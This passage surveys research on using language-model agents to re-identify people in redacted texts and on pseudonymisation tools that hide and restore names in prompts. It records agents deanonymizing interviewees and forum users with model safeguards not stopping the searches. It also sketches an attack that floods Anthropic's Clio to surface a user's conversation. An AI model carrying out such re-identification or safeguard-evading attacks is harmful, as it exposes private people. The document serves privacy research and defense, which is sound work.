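Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, ran such a test on rulings by Switzerland's highest court. Over a decade, the country had already registered at least 18 requests for name changes after someone re-identified a convicted person. The researchers asked several models to name the hidden person in 7,673 rulings from 2019. The court, which knows the real names, checked the plausible guesses and found that the models had identified one person.

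Most of these models were small. The researchers tried GPT-4 only on the 50 rulings where other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it declined to guess. The models also had no web access, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

The same approach worked well on famous people. The researchers took 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, paraphrased them and hid the names. Given the first 1,000 characters, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in 71% of cases. The scoring was generous, since the model had five guesses and "Max Orwell" would count as correct for George Orwell. But the model could clearly identify people who appeared often in its training data.

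The researchers then tested whether news articles could supply knowledge the models lacked. They found seven rulings in which they could identify the person themselves by combining several newspaper reports. A search program picked passages from a collection of news articles, about half of them relevant, and GPT-4 read these passages along with a summary of the ruling. It identified five of the seven people, although it gave the full name only once. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 identified the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

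At the time, Nyffenegger and colleagues judged the risk to be minimal in the vast majority of cases. They had put a lot of effort into collecting the right articles by hand, and an attacker would have had to do the same.

### Models that search the web

A model with web search can find the articles itself. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details redacted. Of these, 125 were with scientists, most of whom described a recent project. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and another to search the web for those publications.

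The second model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared each transcript with the publication the model had found and accepted six of the matches. A matching thesis identifies the interviewee, but a matching paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those people. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent these searches.

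Some of the scientists had criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that their employers might not allow. When Li told Anthropic about the matches, the company replied that participants had agreed to publication of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues repeated the attack in February 2026 with 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, a precision of 82%. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the person's academic profile. The scientists did not confirm the matches in either study, so the true success rate is uncertain.

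In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were reliably known. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, account names and personal links, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so its precision was 90%. In nearly all the other cases it gave no answer. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

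These prices also matter for the EU's test of whether data are anonymous, which is based on the methods someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. A method that takes a few minutes and a few dollars is hard to rule out.

A model may identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked records to real people while doing an ordinary task. In a separate test on film ratings that Netflix had published without names, agents given the least information per person identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

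### How far the forum results carry over

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so 67% is probably too high for most anonymous users. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people. Even if it does, an attacker's precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who appear in the attacker's sources. Of these, the attacker names a share $t$ correctly and a share $m$ wrongly. Of the people who don't appear there, the attacker wrongly names a share $f$. Then

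$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose $t$ is 50% and both $m$ and $f$ are 5%. If everyone can be found, 91% of the attacker's answers are right. If only one target in ten can be found, the same method gets only 50% of its answers right. The attacker can restore the precision by being more cautious, but will then identify fewer people.

Lermen and colleagues measured this trade-off by splitting Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and having a model match the two. Even when only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9% of the matchable users, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. An attacker who accepts only confident matches can therefore identify a few people in a large collection, even if most are safe.

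Having more text also makes people easier to identify. In another test, the researchers matched Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. The same risk arises when a company keeps one user's chats together under a pseudonym.

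### What a defense costs

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a defense called AURA. A model with web search first finds the details in each transcript that could identify the person. AURA then masks those passages, writes several possible replacements, and chooses the version that reveals the least about the person. If several versions are equally safe, it chooses the one that preserves the useful content best.

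To test AURA, the researchers ran the earlier attack on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 in which it had identified a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They applied AURA and several other methods to these 53, then used three models with web search to attack the results. To measure how much useful information survived, they used another model to check 4,758 pairs, each combining a fact about the interviewee with something the interviewee had said.

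| Method | Re-identified, of 53 | Useful information kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6 |
| One rewrite by a model, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0 |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5 |
| Earlier anonymizer with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3 |
| AURA, adapted to each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1 |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0 |
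| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3 |

Presidio kept nearly all the information but left about half to three-quarters of the people identifiable. Some of the others may have gone unidentified only by chance, because a repeated search doesn't always find the same person. AURA gave much better protection but lost about a quarter of the information. The random replacement uses differential privacy, which adds noise to give a mathematical guarantee, but the strictest setting made the text useless.

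AURA kept over 96% of the facts about what people had said. It mainly lost facts about who they were, which a researcher would need to learn, for example, whether young biologists use AI differently from older ones. Li and colleagues didn't test how the rewriting would affect a model's advice.

Rewriting only the 53 vulnerable transcripts, which make up 4% of the collection, would lose about a quarter of their information, or roughly 1% of the information in the whole collection. But this protects only the people the first search can find. A scientist whose paper is still under review may become identifiable once the paper is published, when the transcript is already public.

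### Why the estimates differ so much

The Swiss researchers identified one person across 7,673 rulings, while Lermen and colleagues identified two-thirds of their forum users. Both results can be right because the Swiss models had to rely on what they had learned about a person in training, and most people in court rulings aren't famous. The forum users, however, had written many posts and had professional profiles online.

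The attacker in the Erlangen e-mail test compared word patterns within one collection and couldn't look anything up. An agent that reads a message about a particular deal might find a news report that names the people involved, so 3.94% is not an upper limit on the risk from current models.

The share of people identified also depends on the denominator. Li identified six of the 24 scientists who mentioned published work, or 25%, but those six are only 5% of all the scientists interviewed. Palacios and colleagues cite a similar case from Washington State, where hospital discharge records included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. Researchers matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records, which is 43% of that group but a tiny fraction of everyone who had been in hospital.

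An average risk is therefore a poor guide to whether a text is safe to share. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 redacted notes, and ten concern accidents that the local newspaper covered. If an agent can identify seven of those ten patients and nobody else, the average risk is 0.7%, but the risk for those ten is 70%. Before releasing the notes, the hospital could have an approved agent try to identify the patients, then generalize or withhold the notes of any patients it identifies.

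## Restored values and leaks through the model's output

Identifying a patient by searching outside sources requires access to the redacted text. A name can also appear in the model's answer, often because the user's own program restores it there. Restoration should put every real name back in its place, but it can insert the wrong name or fail to insert one.

### One letter, out and back

Suppose a doctor on the transplant ward asks a model for a letter:

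> Anna Kowalski gave a kidney to Peter Marsh on 3 March. On 9 March Kowalski had a fever. Write to her family doctor.

The program sends "[PERSON-1] gave a kidney to [PERSON-2]" and keeps a table that matches each placeholder to a name. If the model writes that PERSON-1 developed a fever six days after the operation, the program looks up PERSON-1 in the table and replaces it with "Anna Kowalski". *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (Hou, Shang and colleagues, 2025) treats restoration as the same replacement in reverse. Restoration needs no detector because the table already lists the placeholders to look for.

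This works only if the lookup table is correct and the model repeats each placeholder or surrogate in a form the program recognizes. The table in this section shows five ways it can fail. In the fourth, the recipient is Anna's brother Jan Kowalski, not Peter Marsh.

| What goes wrong | The model's draft | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|
| The model alters a placeholder | [PATIENT-1] has a fever | [PATIENT-1] has a fever |
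| The model invents a placeholder | Please call [PERSON-3] | Please call [PERSON-3] |
| The model drops a placeholder | The donor has a fever | The donor has a fever |
| The program gives both Kowalskis one placeholder | [PERSON-1] must keep taking drugs against rejection | Anna Kowalski must keep taking drugs against rejection |
| "Hull" stands for Leeds, but the model means the real Hull | Refer her to Hull Royal Infirmary | Refer her to Leeds Royal Infirmary |

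The doctor will notice a leftover placeholder, and "the donor" is clear enough. The last two letters look finished, but one assigns the recipient's drugs to the donor and the other names a hospital that doesn't exist. (The real one is Leeds General Infirmary.)

Sometimes the model has a good reason to change a surrogate. If the surrogate in a German text is "Köln", a good English translation uses "Cologne", and a program searching for "Köln" won't find it. This may be one reason translation got worse in tests by Hou and colleagues. When they replaced the names of people, places and organizations with others of the same kind, a score measuring overlap with human translations fell from 12.2 to 9.9.

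### A benchmark in Russian and English

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested how well tools pseudonymise documents and later restore the original values, using invented contracts, certificates, business letters, personnel documents and hospital discharge summaries. The final test in October 2026 used 1,000 documents in Russian and 1,000 in British English. About 40% of them contained typos, unusual number formats or similar noise. The table gives results in percent for some of the tools, including one that Beskorovainyi built on top of two of the others.

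| Tool and language | Documents with a complete value left visible | The same, documents without noise | Identification numbers found | Names, addresses and organizations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pii-guard, Russian | 60.8 | 41.2 | 92.4 | 73.4 |
| Beskorovainyi's tool, Russian | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| GLiNER Guard, English | 58.3 | 38.3 | 95.4 | 88.9 |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter, English | 81.1 | 81.6 | 95.7 | 84.4 |
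| Beskorovainyi's tool, English | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Part of the problem is that each document contained nearly 30 values, and missing even one leaves private information exposed. But GLiNER Guard also did worse on documents than on shorter texts, where it found 98.7% of names, addresses and organizations. It sometimes hid a full name at the top of a document but missed the same name in the signature. Once Beskorovainyi's tool finds a name, it hides every later mention of it.

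The table penalizes tools that don't try to find organizations. Excluding organizations lowers the failure rate to 31.5% for pii-guard and 33.0% for Privacy Filter. The table also favors Beskorovainyi's own tool, which went through six earlier rounds of development on documents from the same generator and shares the generator's code for checking identification numbers. Beskorovainyi published the final documents and rules before the test, so the tool could not have been tuned to those particular documents, but a real contract may look quite different.

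The test of restoring original values used two small open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. Each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 documents per language. Across the 760 English answers, the program failed to restore one placeholder. Gemma had altered 63 placeholders and Qwen two, but the program can restore placeholders despite changes such as a missing bracket.

Russian was harder because Russian names change their endings. "To Kharitonov" is "Kharitonovu", but the placeholder has no ending, so the program has to add the right one. It restored about 94.6% of name placeholders correctly, and roughly a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name. Of the 289 failures in both languages, 188 were wrong surname forms, such as the plural "Kharitony" for one man called Kharitonov. In another 82, the program had stored the name wrongly before the model received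 any text.

Earlier versions of the scoring program accepted those plurals and would have rated the restoration of all Russian placeholders 99.8% to 99.9% successful. Even the latest version doesn't check whether a name returned to the right place in the letter. It would have missed an error in an early version of the tool, which gave a landlord and a tenant with the same surname the same placeholder. Beskorovainyi considers this error worse than a leak because users are unlikely to notice it.

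A strict restoration program can fail to restore a value when the model makes a trivial change to its tag. The tool pii-guard uses long tags that resemble web code, and in one answer Gemma left the closing slash out of 29 of them. The tool's own program restored none of the 29, while a less strict one restored them all. With pii-guard's standard instructions, Qwen used no tags in 25 of 40 answers. The restoration rate doesn't count dropped tags as failures, and it leaves out placeholders that the models invented. Qwen invented 85 in its Russian answers on the final documents, often an [ORG_2] for an organization that the document never named.

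When a model leaves a surrogate out of its answer, it might have left out the original value too. In *Veil-Then-Reveal*, Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll (2026) found that three small models repeated between 42% and 80% of the surrogates in their prompts, and that the program restored every one they repeated. In a separate test with one of the models, 38.2% of the original values appeared in the restored answers, compared with 38.4% when the prompts were unprotected, so the surrogates hardly made the model drop anything it would otherwise have mentioned.

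### Preempt: encryption for names, noise for numbers

Anyone who steals a table of names and placeholders can undo the replacement. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, in *Prϵϵmpt*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describe a system that stores only a secret key. It works in six steps:

1. A detector labels names, ages, salaries, account numbers and other sensitive details.
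2. The program encrypts details whose exact value doesn't affect the answer. Format-preserving encryption keeps the shape of the original, so the social security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469.
3. The program adds random noise to numbers that the answer depends on, such as an age or a salary.
4. If the user has specified that one number follows from another, the program calculates it from the noised value, so that $11,500 a month goes with $138,000 a year.
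5. The model answers the altered prompt.
6. The program decrypts names and account numbers in the answer. It can't remove the noise from the other numbers, because it hasn't kept the originals.

The noise satisfies a rule called metric differential privacy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two possible salaries, and let $M$ be the random process that produces the number the model sees. For every possible output $y$,

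$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\epsilon\,|x-x'|} \, \Pr[M(x')=y]$$

The closer two salaries are, the harder it is to tell them apart from the output. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who earns $12,000 a month and asks for a savings plan. Suppose the program works in steps of $500 with $\epsilon = 0.5$ per step and picks a value $k$ steps from the truth with probability proportional to $e^{-0.5k}$. It sends the true $12,000 about 24% of the time, $11,500 about 15% of the time, and a number within $1,000 of the truth 72% of the time.

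The noise hides the user's exact salary from the provider, but not whether the user is well paid. If a provider that sees $11,500 had considered $11,000 and $12,000 equally likely, the output can make it at most 73% confident in either. But $7,000 and $12,000 are ten steps apart, so the output can make one of them up to 148 times as likely as the other.

A user earns $12,000 a month, but the model sees a substitute salary of $11,500. If it recommends saving 20%, the user will read $2,300 instead of $2,400, which hardly matters for a savings plan. But if the user asks about a loan that requires an income of $11,800 a month, the model will wrongly answer that they don't qualify, and nothing in the answer will show that the salary was false.

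The protection also applies to one session at a time. If the program draws new noise whenever the user mentions the salary, the provider can average the noisy values. In this example, a single value is typically off by about $1,400, but the average of ten is off by about $440.

Encryption did little harm in the tests. When GPT-4o translated sentences containing names into German, the overlap score was 0.287 when the names were left unchanged and 0.278 when they were encrypted. GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about facts in a document when format-preserving encryption hid the details. It got 71% right when long random strings replaced the details and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as an eight-digit zip code. The strings may have been harder to copy accurately. These tests are small, but they suggest a model handles a false value better when it looks like a real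 one.

The noise more clearly reduced accuracy on questions that required calculations from financial reports, where the program altered every number except the years. GPT-4o's median error was zero with the original numbers, 40% with $\epsilon = 0.1$, 7.8% with 0.5, 4.1% with 1 and 2.4% with 2. GPT-4o made no mistakes when comparing noised credit card balances, but noise could easily reverse the order of two numbers as close as the exchange rates in the earlier euro question.

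Elmahallawy and colleagues, who built a rival system, ran Preempt on 10,000 synthetic documents. It reused 875 surrogates for different names, and only 72.9% of names were restored correctly. Preempt can also decrypt something it never encrypted. For example, if the model recommends a helpline, Preempt may turn the real telephone number into a meaningless one. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest checking the answer against the original prompt, but then the program has to keep the prompt, which contains everything a stolen table would reveal.

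### Surrogates against placeholders

In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) argues that realistic surrogates are both more useful and safer than placeholders. The program replaces "Sarah Mitchell" with "Ashley Wise" before the request leaves the user's computer and keeps an encrypted table there. Jathanna compared its surrogates with typed placeholders from Microsoft's Presidio on 1,124 synthetic requests. Requests altered with surrogates had a similarity score of 94.9%, compared with 81.6% for those altered with placeholders.

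The score compares the altered request with the original request, not the two answers. "My name is Ashley Wise" resembles "My name is Sarah Mitchell" more closely than "My name is [PERSON]" does, so surrogates were almost certain to score higher. Replacing a real illness with a false one would also score well, even though it could make the advice wrong. Jathanna's complaint that a letter comes back addressed to "[PERSON]" applies only to placeholders that a program can't turn back into the original names, so indexed placeholders would have been a fairer comparison.

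In a second test, Claude Haiku tried to recover 196 hidden details from 100 requests. It recovered three from the placeholders (one name and two places) and none from the surrogates. The difference could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the result of the larger test by Maier and colleagues, in which a model chose the right name more often when a placeholder marked the gap.

Surrogates make restoration harder because a false name is also an ordinary word. SurrogateShield first looks for the complete surrogate. If it can't find "Ashley Wise", it looks for "Ashley" and "Wise" separately, and then for similar spellings. If it finds the full name, it doesn't search for the parts, because that could change "Ashley County" elsewhere in the answer. But a letter that begins "Dear Ashley Wise" and later mentions "Ms. Wise" would keep the false surname. Jathanna reports a restoration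 failure rate of zero, but this rate counts only surrogates that the program never found, so the leftover "Ms. Wise" would not count as a failure.

Shifting dates, unlike replacing them with placeholders, lets the program restore dates that the model calculates. If the program moves every date in the transplant note forward by 49 days, the fever falls on 27 April, and a model that recommends a blood test two days later writes 29 April. That date wasn't in the prompt, so no table contains it, but the program can subtract 49 days and write 11 March.

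Elmahallawy and colleagues tested this on 97 documents with two dates each. Calculated dates were restored correctly 97.9% of the time when the program shifted both dates by the same amount, and never when it encrypted each date separately. But the shifts were about six years, so they often moved past events into the future. The model used the right tense in only 5.2% of cases with the shifted dates, compared with 73.2% with the original dates. Shifting the prompt's current date by the same amount raised this to 77.3%.

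### Names over several turns

In a chat, the program has to keep its replacements consistent across messages. Suppose the doctor's first message mentions Anna Kowalski, who becomes PERSON-1, and the third mentions "Ms. Kowalski". If the program assigns her PERSON-3, the model will treat her as a different patient. If the numbering restarts with each message, the error is worse, because PERSON-1 can be Kowalski in one message and Marsh in the next. The program may then put Marsh's name into advice about Kowalski's fever.

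Beskorovainyi's tool keeps the same replacements for the whole session and gives an ambiguous mention its own placeholder. This can keep the model from connecting two mentions of the same person, but the tool still restores the right name. Giving two people the same placeholder is the more dangerous error, because the tool then can't determine which name to restore.

Using the same replacements across sessions makes it easier for the provider to link those sessions. Preempt uses one key per user, so the same name should receive the same replacement every time. The system by Elmahallawy and colleagues changes its replacements with each session, which prevents this linking but also keeps the model from recognizing a patient from an earlier session. They didn't test long conversations.

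SurrogateShield keeps two copies of each chat, one with real names for the screen and one with surrogates for the provider. This matters because a chat program normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. If it sent the copy on the screen, the provider would receive every name the program had just restored as soon as the user sent a second message.

### When a summary repeats a missed name

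If the detector misses a name, the model can repeat it to people who never saw the original text. This happened when Pham and colleagues tested the prompts of Anthropic's tool Clio. Unusual names leaked into some summaries, especially when the user had asked for the name to stay unchanged.

Common first names leaked too, appearing in 7.6% of summaries, mostly because names such as Austin and Virginia are also places. The user's request did not change that rate, but it raised the rate for names that resemble minerals from 11.3% to 35.4%.

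A name in one summary may not reach an analyst, because Clio groups similar summaries, discards small groups and writes a new summary of each remaining group. Claude then rates how well each new summary protects privacy, from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated below 3. Pham and colleagues tried the rating step on individual summaries with leaked names. The average score was 1.4 for common names but 2.3 for unusual ones. The leak didn't lower the score at all in about 10% of cases with unusual names, compared with 0.6% of cases with common names. A model that doesn't recognize a name when writing a summary may also fail to recognize it when checking one.

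Pham and colleagues also describe a possible attack, which they didn't carry out. Someone who can read Clio's final reports could start many conversations containing a particular user's name, so that the user's real conversation ends up in a group large enough for Clio to keep. The paper's leakage rates come from invented conversations and only two of Clio's steps, so they don't estimate how often the real tool exposes anyone.

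### When the model supplies the name

A model can also name someone whose name it never received. If a user asks about "[PERSON-1], who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*", the answer may well mention Orwell. With a less famous person, the model might work out the name from a job, a town and a date. If the answer includes the name, it reveals it to readers who could not have identified the person themselves.

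A model that fills in the correct name may have guessed it by luck rather than inferred it from the text. The model that Landes and colleagues trained on invented names filled a blank with "Jones". Many hospitals have a Dr. Jones, so that guess would sometimes be right. Likewise, if a model calls the patient "Smith" in 1,000 redacted letters and 1% of the patients have that name, it will be right ten times.

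A tester can tell recovered names from guesses by comparing the model's answers for letters about people named Smith with its answers for similar letters about other people. If "Smith" appears equally often in both, the model is guessing. Jathanna's attack did not include this comparison, so some of the three details it recovered may be lucky guesses. Wrong names can also do harm by linking a diagnosis or a crime to someone unconnected to the case.

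### When the wrong person reads the restored answer

Restoring every placeholder is safe only if the reader may know every name in the answer. Suppose Kowalski donated her kidney anonymously to Marsh, and the hospital asks the model for a letter to him. The model writes "[PERSON-1] is recovering well", where [PERSON-1] stands for Kowalski. If the program restores every placeholder, the letter reveals the donor's name to Marsh, even though the detector and the model made no mistake. The program should restore only the names Marsh may see, and replace [PERSON-1] with "your donor".

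A shared table creates a similar risk. SurrogateShield uses one table for all the documents it has indexed for search, so that any conversation can restore names from them. This is harmless on one person's computer, but in a law firm it could show an employee the name of a client whose file they aren't allowed to open.

### When a model memorizes what the detector missed

A hospital that trains a model on de-identified letters also trains it on every name the detector missed. Jathanna cites a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that language models memorize some of their training text and can reproduce it when prompted. At the rates in Beskorovainyi's benchmark, GLiNER Guard would leave a complete value visible in about 58,000 of 100,000 English letters, and Beskorovainyi's tool would do so in about 200. A model won't memorize most of these values, but the hospital can't undo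 the memorization of those it does.

How names are replaced affects what a leak looks like. If the training letters contain placeholders, an ordinary patient name in the model's output is either a real name that was missed during redaction and memorized, or one the model invented. If they contain surrogates, the output will be full of false names and a real one won't stand out. This makes leaks harder for an attacker to exploit and for the hospital to find.

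The hospital can measure the risk with planted names. It makes up 200 rare names, adds 100 of them to the training letters and keeps the other 100 out. After training, the hospital gives the model the beginning of a letter for each name and checks how often the model completes the name. If the model completes the planted names more often than the others, it has memorized them, and it may also have memorized real names that the detector missed.
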